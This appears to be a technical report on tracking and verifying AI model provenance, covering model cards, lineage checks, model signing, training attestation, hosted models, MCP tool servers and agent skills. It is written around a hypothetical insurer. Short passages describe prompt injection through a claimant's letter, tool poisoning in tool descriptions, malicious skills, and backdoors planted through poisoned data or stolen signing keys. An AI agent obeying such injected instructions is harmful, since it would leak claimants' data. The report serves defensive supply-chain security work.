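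But some of the gaps must come from the cards themselves. The generator treated all the models in the same way, yet it found limitations for 49% of those with both a paper and a declared dataset, and for only 7% of those with neither. The figures for licences and datasets are probably the most reliable in the study, because publishers can enter both in structured fields that a program can read easily.

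The 39% figure covers only models with more than 100 downloads, which make up 3.3% of Hugging Face, and 84% of the models in that study generate text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined all 1.92 million models on the site in August 2025 and found that only 7.1% declared a training dataset. Training datasets are therefore recorded much less often for the less-downloaded models that make up the rest of the site.

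### Filled fields that don't hold up

A name in the datasets field helps only if readers can tell which dataset it refers to. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from model cards and could match 10,193 of them, or 81%, to a dataset on Hugging Face. Some names omitted the dataset's owner, so "insurance-qa" might refer to any of several datasets. The generator would count the field as filled even if the name couldn't be matched.

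Licence records have a similar weakness. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three common permissive licences. Only 171 of the repositories (4.2%) contained the full licence text, which the licences require anyone redistributing the work to include.

Records can also get worse as people build on one another's models. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports "license drift" in 8.05% of the fine-tuning links it examined. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that model cards tend to become shorter from one generation to the next and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A fine-tuned model's card may therefore contain very little information that its publisher has checked, even if many of its fields are filled in.

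### How projects adopt and update models

A company's code is also evidence of which models it uses, because loading a model usually takes a recognisable command, and the model's name often appears beside it. For *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for 355 such patterns.

In a sample of 383 files matched by a simple text search, 73 (19%) were false alarms, for example because the command was in a comment or belonged to an unrelated package. The researchers reduced these errors by analysing the structure of the code, which also let them follow a model's name when a developer had stored it in a variable. The insurer could use the same method to look for models that its teams never recorded.

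They then compared successive releases of 310 active projects, a total of 2,814 pairs.

| | Models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with a change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals, as a share of all changes | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Changes that developers documented | 37.9% | 66.7% |

Projects add models but rarely remove them. In projects where the number of models grew, it typically doubled from the first release that used one, while the number of libraries in growing projects rose by about 29%. Developers documented only 17% of model removals. An inventory that relies on release notes will miss most changes and may keep listing models the project no longer uses.

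The comparison slightly understates how much models change. Version updates account for 39% of the library changes, but the study has no such category for models. If a publisher replaces a model's weights under the same name, a project that never specified a commit can load the new weights without any change to its code.

The count of additions includes existing models used in a second place, not just new models. Some of the models also never reach users. Developers gave a reason for 328 changes, of which 107 related to gaps in testing, and many of these involved adding a model only to test something else. Like development packages, such models should be in the inventory with a label showing their purpose.

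### Whether the declared base model is the real one

To trace a fault from a base model, the insurer depends on publishers naming the models they started from. Jewitt and colleagues found that 29.6% of models on Hugging Face declared a base model. Some of the others have no parent to declare, but many are fine-tuned models whose publishers left the field blank.

Other files can fill some of the gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combined configuration files with the structured fields in model cards and found a possible parent for 93.46% of the models in its dataset, though these candidates still needed checking. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the text of model cards for model names instead of using the structured fields. The names it found included the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases.

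Gaps in the records matter more when models descend from long chains of other models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found that 42.8% of base models had been fine-tuned from another model, and one chain was 40 deep. Most chains are one or two generations long. But if publishers recorded each link correctly 90% of the time and errors were independent, a chain of three links would be entirely correct only 73% of the time.

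Nobody seems to know how often publishers identify a model's parent correctly. Hugging Face doesn't verify the parent links they enter, and the few small checks that exist used unusually well-documented models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), for instance, found public support for all 22 parent links it used, and strong evidence for 15 of them. The study included those links because they were already documented, so they are weak evidence about obscure models with one-line descriptions.

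*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes three cases of false or disputed claims about models. In June 2024, people discovered that Llama3-V had copied much of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. That September, the developers of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but outsiders compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. In July 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet before a neutral party could repeat it.

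All three disputes depended on evidence from the models' weights or behaviour, because a model card can't be used to verify itself. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay very close to its parent's, while the weights of two models trained separately have almost nothing in common, even if the models have the same size and structure.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, uses this to test whether one model was derived from another. It reads 100 to 300 MB from the same positions in each model, which may be 15 GB in size, and compares the numbers with those from 37 well-known base models. One of its measures is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

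In a test on models with well-documented parents, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 it scored and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with a wrong parent. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) used a different measure on ten public models and correctly separated three relatives of LLaMA-2 from seven unrelated models. Both samples are small, but the methods seem accurate when the true parent is among the candidates and nobody has tried to hide it.

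Merged models, which Friedman and Leiserson singled out as hard to document, are more difficult. Merging usually means taking a weighted average of several models' weights:

merged model ≈ a × (model A) + b × (model B) + c × (model C), where a + b + c = 1

If the candidate parent models are known, modelDNA can estimate the proportions in which they were merged. The published proportions for one model, Monarch-7B, were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But when the tool analysed a descendant of Monarch-7B without Monarch-7B on the candidate list, it assigned a 44% share to a grandparent, producing a plausible but incorrect recipe.

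These methods can't detect distillation, because a developer who trains a new model on another model's answers copies none of its weights. Someone can also hide a model's origin from most of modelDNA's measures by rearranging its weights without changing how it behaves. The methods don't work on hosted models either. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* proposes a method that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, but many providers don't reveal those.

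A check would take the insurer a few minutes and could fill in one of the unknowns in its record. If Example-7B matched an older model, the insurer could list that model as a likely ancestor and search for warnings about it. If nothing matched, the ancestry should stay "unknown", because Example Lab may have started from a model that isn't among the 37.

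## How a record can be checked against what was built

A bill of materials is a claim by its author. If Example Lab sent the insurer a record naming the datasets behind Example-7B, the insurer could check that every field was filled in, but not that the lab had used those datasets. Comparing weights can expose a false claim about a parent model, but not one about training data. The model's developer has to collect evidence of which data it used during training, in a form that outsiders can check later.

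### What each kind of evidence proves

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers three kinds of claim about a model: that these are its exact files, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A", so an insurer or anyone else relying on one of these claims first has to decide whether to trust A.

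| Evidence | What it proves about Example-7B | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The insurer's copy is identical to the one that somebody hashed | Who published the hash, and whether the original was safe |
| Signature | Somebody with Example Lab's key or login approved exactly these files | How the lab made the files, and whether a thief had the key |
| Build attestation | The training system recorded these inputs, steps and outputs | Whether the system's record is truthful |
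| Hardware-backed attestation | A genuine processor was running this exact training software | Whether the software and data were any good, and flaws in the hardware |

A hash on the model's own download page gives little protection against an intruder, who can replace the file and the hash together. A digital signature makes that harder. The signer combines the hash with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a replacement file. The G7 list has a field for the signature of a record's author, which shows only who made the claims.

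The system that trains a model issues a build attestation, which links the model to its inputs. But if Example Lab runs that system, the lab is still vouching for itself. Some processors can reduce this problem with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that even the machine's operator can't normally read or change. The processor signs a statement of which software started inside the TEE, using a key that the operator can't extract.

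### Signing a model, step by step

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe an open format for signing models. Staff at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The format works with ordinary long-lived keys, but the accompanying tool uses Sigstore by default, a free service that spares publishers from having to look after keys. Example Lab would sign Example-7B like this:

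1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It can hash very large files in pieces.
2. It puts the name and hash of each file into a single list, the manifest.
3. An employee or the lab's training system logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, which expires soon afterwards.
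4. The tool signs the manifest. Sigstore adds the event to a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones.
5. The tool saves the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry in a small separate file, which the lab publishes with the model.

The insurer downloads the model and the signature file and runs the tool's "verify" command, giving the identity it expects, such as release@example-lab.com. The tool checks the signature and the log entry, then hashes the files on the insurer's disk and compares the hashes with the manifest, so verification fails if a single byte differs.

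Stating the expected identity is the easiest step to get wrong. An impostor can sign a malicious model with their own account, and the signature will be valid. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's documentation, explains that verification has no sensible defaults, so users have to choose whom to trust. The insurer should get the lab's signing identity from somewhere other than the page that offers the model.

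CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory, since somebody could alter the files in between.

According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, each certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, so a thief can't use an old one. Customers can still verify the signature years later using the log entry. Example Lab can also use the log to discover models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

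A signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing just the weights, which leaves templates and configuration files open to tampering. A template can add text to every question a user asks, so an attacker may be able to change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. Signing the whole folder protects these files as well.

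### Who signs models

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool's package page still listed it as "Alpha" that October.

NVIDIA has gone furthest. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers check its signature with NVIDIA's certificate. This confirms that the copy is the one NVIDIA published, but not that it matches Meta's release. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so the signature also can't reveal tampering between training and signing. To detect that, CoSAI recommends a separate attestation at the end of training.

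IBM signs its Granite models and publishes the identity that customers should expect, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls signing "an experimental feature" that may change. Google tested automatic signing with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signs each model on upload, using the uploader's identity. This takes no effort from the publisher, so it could spread quickly, but anyone who takes over a publisher's account also gets valid signatures.

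None of these announcements gives any figures on how many customers check the signatures. A signature that nobody checks protects nobody.

### The signed model and the copy people run

People who run models on their own computers often use a quantised copy instead of the weights that the developer released. The copy stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A third party usually makes the copy, and its hash doesn't match the original's. The third party could sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest one could sign a backdoored copy just as easily.

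The way to check a copy is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined whether publishers disclose enough for anyone to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and excluded two that had no weights. None of the other 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and settings behind the conversion program. GGUF has no field for these details. Publishers could have put them in the model cards, but only 19 cards named the program's release and none named the compiler.

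The missing details matter because of rounding. To calculate a × b + c, some builds of the program round once, at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. The difference is tiny, but it can make the program choose a different scale for a block of weights and so write different bytes.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four unusually well-documented repositories. Following the model cards alone, they matched one. When they added the right rounding setting and the number format of each part of the model, which they could read from the published file, they matched seven on one type of processor and five on another. They also needed the publisher's calibration file, a set of statistics that guides the conversion. When they recomputed it for one model from the same text, 141 of 335 blocks of weights came out differently.

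One compiler setting made the two types of processor produce matching output in the main test, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model checked. Unless publishers adopt that setting or record their own, a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, because a conversion without tampering on another machine could also produce one. The insurer can avoid the problem by downloading the signed weights and converting them itself.

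### Recording the training run

Repeating a training run may not reproduce its weights, so the evidence has to come from the run itself.

Software projects already have a framework for this, called in-toto. Each step produces a signed statement listing the hashes of its input and output files. The project's owner also signs a plan that sets out the steps, their order and who may sign for each. For claims-model, the dataset should have the same hash when it leaves the cleaning step and when it enters training. If somebody swapped the dataset in between, the hashes would differ and the check would fail. An OMS signature file also contains an in-toto statement, but that statement lists only the finished files.

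Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of grades for how well such records resist forgery. Google (2023) proposed using it for models, together with Sigstore. Version 1.0 of the SLSA specification has three build levels, which would apply to a model roughly as follows:

- **Level 1:** a record of the training run exists, but the developer could have made it up.
- **Level 2:** a hosted service runs the training and signs the record itself.
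- **Level 3:** the service also isolates runs from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the developer's training script.

The levels grade the service and not the data, so a model that learned from a poisoned dataset could still reach Level 3.

Four research systems go further and produce a signed bill of materials for the model. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that independently records how a model is trained. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings, and the platform trains the model. It then hashes all the inputs and outputs, writes a CycloneDX AIBOM and an in-toto statement, and signs both. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code might falsify the record. They must choose from a few built-in workflows for classification and regression, so the insurer couldn't fine-tune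 Example-7B there.

Producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But those runs differed only in the number of passes through the data, so they don't show how long the platform would take to hash a 15 GB model.

The researchers' own threat analysis lists several ways to defeat the platform. It would accept a poisoned dataset in a valid format. An attacker who stole the signing key could forge records, and one who broke out of the container that isolates each run could corrupt the training. The platform also scans its containers with Trivy, which attackers poisoned two months after the paper appeared, so even an independent platform has dependencies that need tracking.

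*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that runs each stage of the pipeline inside a hardware-based trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs a record of the stage's inputs, outputs and software. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the finished model back to the original data.

They tested it by fine-tuning two language models, and it slowed training by less than 8%. They describe these tests as preliminary, and they argue that the design would stop attacks but did not stage any to check. Their prototype uses an Intel feature that protects the main processor, but most large models train on GPUs, where they acknowledge that attestation is still difficult. They also leave out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a TEE by observing signals such as timing.

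*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes signing every dataset, script, configuration file and set of weights separately, with links showing which came from which. The paper compares this design with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards, but without taking any measurements. Parts of the comparison overstate TAIBOM's advantages. The paper credits it with detecting poisoned data, but a hash can only show that the data changed after somebody signed it. The paper also faults SPDX for not distinguishing training data from test data, although SPDX 3.0 does distinguish them.

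TAIBOM acknowledges that it has no procedure yet for withdrawing the signatures on everything made from a dataset that turns out to be poisoned. Hashing petabytes of data may also be impractical, so it suggests signing only a sample of the blocks. An attacker who could read the signed list would then know to tamper only with the unsigned blocks.

Radanliev and colleagues sign the record that their monitoring programs collect, and they tested whether other sites could rebuild a job's software from it. Three of the four sites reproduced the container exactly. The exceptions occurred where a site blocked the service that looks up hashes. The researchers put overall fidelity at 98.7% and attribute the shortfall to operating-system libraries missing from the record. Checking a record's structure took a median of 47 milliseconds, and looking up known flaws in its components took 2.3 seconds on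 average, but neither figure includes any slowdown of the job. The tests are good evidence that the record captured the software, but they provide little evidence about whether it would expose a dishonest developer, since nobody in the tests attempted deception.

None of the four evaluations involved training a large language model in ordinary commercial use. The insurer could still get some of the benefit cheaply if its training server signed each run's log with a key the team can't access.

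### Tying entries to test results

A record can also include the results of tests on the finished model, and a buyer can repeat those tests without having seen the training. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached this idea after two disappointing pilots at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

In a project called Smurf, a team designed a detailed AI bill of materials (AIBOM) with ten categories. Many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to keep up. In OPAL, the same team completed the form for Meta's Llama 3.3 models on a laboratory's internal AI platform. Many questions required information that was unpublished or impossible to confirm. The team concluded that a record should focus on information that someone can verify and accept "Undisclosed by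 publisher" as an answer. It also recommended separate questions for developers and for the organisations that deploy their models, because a deployer can't answer questions about the training data.

The third pilot produced the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework. It has 41 fields, chosen to match known attacks on models, and automated scans supply much of the evidence. For example, a field on file safety records whether each file loads under a policy that permits only safe formats. The researchers found no natural place in SPDX 3.0 or CycloneDX 1.6 for several kinds of AIRS evidence, including these loading results.

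In a test on a quantised copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the framework blocked an unsafe pickle-type file and rejected a weights file in which one byte had been changed. The test used only one planted file of each kind, so it shows that the checks work but not how often they would fail.

A harder test used the probabilities the model assigned to certain texts to look for signs of contaminated data. The researchers scored it by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random contaminated example above a random clean one. The test scored 0.646, against 0.512 in a control run and 0.5 for guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples, it caught 50% of the contaminated ones. The equivalent figure in the control run was 26.7%, though guessing would give about 5%. With only 30 examples, chance could explain much of the result. The researchers recommend such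 tests for deciding what to investigate, not for approving a model.

### When every check passes

Suppose an attacker steals the login that Example Lab uses for signing, then publishes a backdoored version of Example-7B. The manifest lists the backdoored files, the identity is the one the insurer expects, and the log contains a matching entry, so verification succeeds. The same weakness let LiteLLM's release system sign malware in October, after attackers had stolen its engineers' tokens. Example Lab could spot the false signature in the log only if someone there was monitoring it. Sigstore was still developing an automatic monitor for this in October 2025.

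Suppose nobody steals anything, but the public dataset insurance-qa already contains 250 planted examples when the insurer downloads it. The insurer hashes the dataset, trains claims-model inside a TEE and signs the result. Every statement in the record is true, but the model has a backdoor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that checking only the model may miss poisoned data. Checking the dataset's hash wouldn't help either, because the insurer computed it after the examples were planted.

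The evidence becomes more useful once someone discovers the problem. If Example Lab finds the false signature, the signature's log entry shows when the attacker signed the model, and the signed manifest gives the hashes of the bad files, so customers can search for them. If researchers expose the planted examples, the insurer can follow the link from insurance-qa to claims-model, and the signature on that link shows that nobody has edited the record since it was signed.

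## Hosted models, agents and tools that change without notice

Hashes and signatures protect files somebody has a copy of, but the hosted models and other services behind the insurer's assistant run on other companies' machines. The assistant also picks some of its inputs only after a claims handler asks a question. So a list made at build time can describe the container image perfectly and still omit much of what shapes an answer. Zhang and colleagues note that bills of materials draw almost entirely on manifests, build settings and source code, which don't capture what a program connects to while it runs.

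### One request, step by step

Suppose the insurer turns the assistant into an agent, so that the model can decide which tools to use. A handler asks whether a policy covers storm damage to a roof, and how strong the wind was that day.

1. The assistant loads its system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every question, from a shared page that claims managers can edit.
2. The document database returns passages from the policy and from a letter the claimant wrote.
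3. The question is difficult, so the gateway library sends all of this to a hosted model.
4. The model asks for wind speeds. The assistant passes the request to a weather company's MCP server, which looks them up in another company's database.
5. The model sets out its answer by following a skill, a kind of agent plugin. It is a folder of written instructions and scripts that someone on the team downloaded from a public marketplace.

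The lock file lists the gateway library and the package that connects the assistant to MCP servers. It contains none of these:

| Dependency | Identifier | Who can change it | What the insurer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Model ID | Provider | A new ID for new weights, if the provider works that way |
| MCP server's tools | Server address and tool names | Weather company | New descriptions or inputs, if the assistant compares them with the old ones |
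| Database behind the MCP server | Probably none that the insurer knows | Its owner | Nothing |
| Skill | Name, publisher and a hash of the folder | Publisher, or anyone who can edit the insurer's copy | Any change to the folder, if the team checks the hash |
| System prompt | None, unless the team gives it a version | Claims managers | Any edit, if the page keeps a history |
| Retrieved documents | Record numbers | Staff, and claimants who send new ones | Which passages the model received, if the assistant logs them |

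The claimant's letter is a security risk as well as a source of facts, because the model processes it alongside its instructions. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to send the claim file to an outside address, the model may follow it. The amount of harm depends on what the tools allow.

### Hosted models

A hosted model's ID is the closest thing it has to a version number. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind each ID never change, and an updated model gets a new ID. The company can still change the software around the model, including the request router and safety classifiers, which occasionally alters the model's behaviour slightly. Some older models also have an alias, a short name that points to the newest dated version. The 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Models overview* says that the company usually moved an alias within a week of a new release,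 and recommends exact versions for finished products.

Recording a model's exact version does not reveal every change. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* acknowledges that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A customer's log of model IDs would not have revealed the bugs, because they were in the infrastructure.

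A customer who buys access through a reseller also has to trust that the reseller is using the right model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its answers, including its mistakes, are distinctive and repeatable. Of 28 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) on six platforms, seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they were supposed to offer. One check cost about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra, an expensive model.

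Those seven results don't prove fraud, because honest providers run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to allow for these differences. The test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a provider secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, though no single response would have revealed it.

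Providers also retire models, and requests to those models then fail. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved projects off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Two people checked a sample of 300, and Kim used their judgements to correct the totals. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. The checkers classed 40% of these late changes as repairs and 45% as planned work with no mention of a failure. Repairs are probably overrepresented because the search terms included phrases such as "model_not_found".

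Some failures were hard to notice. In one application that identified animal breeds, the code handled the error by answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

Longer notice seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. About 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. But 97% of moves away from an OpenAI model with six months' notice were late, as high a share as any. Customers leaving the service with a year's notice also had to rewrite code instead of changing a name, which may have made them plan ahead.

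### Tool servers

An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies the inputs the tool accepts. Some servers are packages that the insurer installs, so a lock file can at least fix their version. For others, like the weather company's, the insurer has only an address.

The official public registry of these servers has grown quickly. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, counted 18,966 active servers in late July 2026. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, found 49,562 records there on 24 October. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports 67,057 servers across several registries in mid-2025, with just over 20,000 in the largest registry.

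Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and found signs of a serious weakness in 11.1%. After checking 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, Kraishan judged only 56% real and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. Most of these servers accepted connections from the network without proper authentication. A server's popularity on GitHub barely predicted its safety.

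Kraishan's scan found no tool poisoning (instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description). *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of 414 live servers in July 2026, reports 47 findings of it. The audit tested running servers that were reachable over the internet, whereas Kraishan searched code for known patterns and could have missed disguised instructions, so the true rate is uncertain.

The evidence that servers change is firmer. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

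Those 8,900 are the more active servers. About 21% of the whole registry had changed. Bharti found a similar rate, with about 19% of entries changing within 89 days. Three-quarters of the servers observed for long enough never changed. The most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

Neither study could detect changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the release histories of 515 servers and found that 54.6% of the tools in the first versions had since been modified or withdrawn. Since a July 2026 revision of the protocol, a server can also offer different tools to different clients, so the insurer should record the list of tools that its own assistant receives.

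Many remote servers stop working. Liu and colleagues tested a group of them every week for 12 weeks, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Wang and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 endpoints from the official registry, and the number they could not reach rose from 40 to 119 in a month.

### Changes after approval

A user normally approves a tool once. In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer, one tool accepted a command and a time limit. In version 0.1.35, the tool also let the agent choose the shell (command interpreter) that ran the command. Every old request still worked, so nothing appeared broken, but a safety rule written for one shell might not hold in another.

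Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, looked for such changes in 604 releases of 39 servers. They found 580 changes that kept old requests working, of which 412 allowed some new input. At least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. These were concentrated in a few servers, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

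They also studied eight products that connect to MCP servers or scan them, running four and reading the code or documentation of the others. They found that six don't prompt the user to approve a tool again when its inputs widen, and couldn't determine whether the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, do.

Asking again would be safer, but too many requests would teach users to click "approve" without reading. The researchers counted how often four rules would have asked about existing tools on the 39 servers over 21 months:

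| When to ask again | Requests for approval | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an identical definition |
| Any change to its inputs | 1,197 | The same, plus changes to descriptions |
| Inputs may allow something new | 645 | The same, plus new behaviour that arrives with narrower inputs |
| Old requests may stop working | 617 | All 412 changes that allowed a new input |

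That averages about 51 requests per server under the strictest rule and 17 under the third, which is the researchers' own. Busy servers would produce more, because the study sampled at most 20 releases of each. The insurer's assistant has only a few tools, so the security team could reasonably review every change.

No rule in the table detects a tool that starts behaving differently while its definition stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses even though the researchers had pinned the servers' versions. A pinned server may still install newer versions of its own dependencies or call an outside service that changes.

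Their remedy is to save a tool's responses to a set of test requests when the tool is approved, then repeat some of the requests later. In one experiment with tampered tools, this reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 of 16 to nine. It missed two tools because none of the test requests triggered their changes. The insurer could use it on the weather server, but not on a tool that sends real payments.

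### Skills from public marketplaces

Skills are easy to publish and copy. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 three marketplaces offered 18,412, 36,109 and 86,800 skills.

Estimates of how many agent skills are dangerous vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites its headline result, that 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, but only 5.2% had a high-severity one. A vulnerability may be an honest mistake, and a much smaller share of skills has been confirmed as malicious. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), a study of 98,380 skills confirmed by observing their behaviour that 157 were malicious, or about 0.16%.

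The share of malicious skills in a single marketplace can be much higher for a time. *SKILLLITE* also cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of its contents. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 in an old copy of the same marketplace, but the researchers had not had time to review everything their scanner flagged.

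Malicious skills may also disappear before anyone counts them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports that 17.3% of the skills found for its sample were in repositories that no longer existed at the time of collection. If the insurer downloaded one of those, its copy may be the only evidence left. The insurer should keep the folder and its hash, and list any scripts in it as software.

### Keeping track, and what it costs

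The insurer can pin versions by using exact model IDs, keeping skills and prompts under version control, and running MCP servers from its own copies where possible. Pinning delays changes that the insurer must eventually make. A hosted model's ID stops working when the provider retires it, so someone has to watch for retirement notices and test the replacement.

A **registry of agents and tools** is the insurer's own list of those it has approved, with an owner for each entry. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests recording an MCP server's version, hash, permissions and last audit, but this is only a concept, with no working tool. The permissions would show whether a compromised agent could pay a claim or only read one.

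A registry needs regular checking. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Storing a hash of each description and rechecking whenever the hash changes works better. For the insurer, the hash should cover the full tool definitions, which Bharti's data did not include.

The assistant's model requests already go through its gateway library, which could record the model ID and time of each one. A similar program between the assistant and the MCP servers could log tool calls. Ameur and colleagues' prototype checks each tool call against the approved definition, which adds about half a millisecond to the call. Deciding whether to accept a changed tool usually took 22 milliseconds but could take more than ten seconds.

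The disadvantage of a gateway is that it concentrates keys and claimants' data in one place, which made LiteLLM attractive to attackers. It also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the information. In Kim's study, 70% of the projects that already had a gateway or similar layer moved off a retired model late, about the same share as projects without one.

A run-time trace records the steps the assistant took to answer one question. For the roof claim, it could contain the prompt's version, the record numbers of the retrieved passages, the model ID, the skill's hash and the definition of the weather tool. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes how to assemble a bill of materials from such records. These records are often spread across several systems, so each needs the same run number, and collecting and matching them takes extra work.

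The insurer also has to decide how much text to keep. If it stores only the letter's record number and somebody later replaces the letter, it can't see what text the model received. Storing the full text turns the log into another collection of medical details to protect.

Scanning an agent's source code takes fewer resources, but current tools often miss how its parts connect. *AgentFlow* (2026), which presents a competing tool, compares three others. One listed 3,615 items and another listed 971, but neither recorded any links between items. The third found 141 components and 22 links, mostly between agents and models. If the weather server turned out to be malicious, a list without links wouldn't show which agents could call it.

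### What the G7 list covers

These dependencies mainly belong in the "system data flow" element of the G7 list. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's examples are the interfaces of outside services, the protocols agents use to communicate with one another, and "web grounding", in which a system exchanges data with an online service such as a search engine. Under this element, the insurer would record that the agent sends places and dates to the weather company.

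The element can be a link or a plain description, so a program may not be able to search it. It describes the connections the insurer designed, but it can't show which tools the agent chose for a particular question or whether those tools had changed since approval.

The group also considered an element for a system's level of decision-making or autonomy, which it recognised could help people judge the damage from a compromise. For example, a poisoned weather tool can do more harm if the agent can pay claims than if it only drafts replies. The group left the element out because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. That is reasonable for an international list, and the insurer can fill most of the gap by recording which actions the agent may take without a person's approval.

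### AI use that nobody recorded

The insurer can't pin or log a service it doesn't know about. For example, a handler might paste a medical report into a free chatbot, or a contractor might write a script that calls a hosted model through their own account.

While reading commit messages, Kim came across several projects that learned a hosted model had been retired only when their requests failed. Providers email retirement notices to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor. The commit messages show that companies lose track of their hosted models, but not how often.

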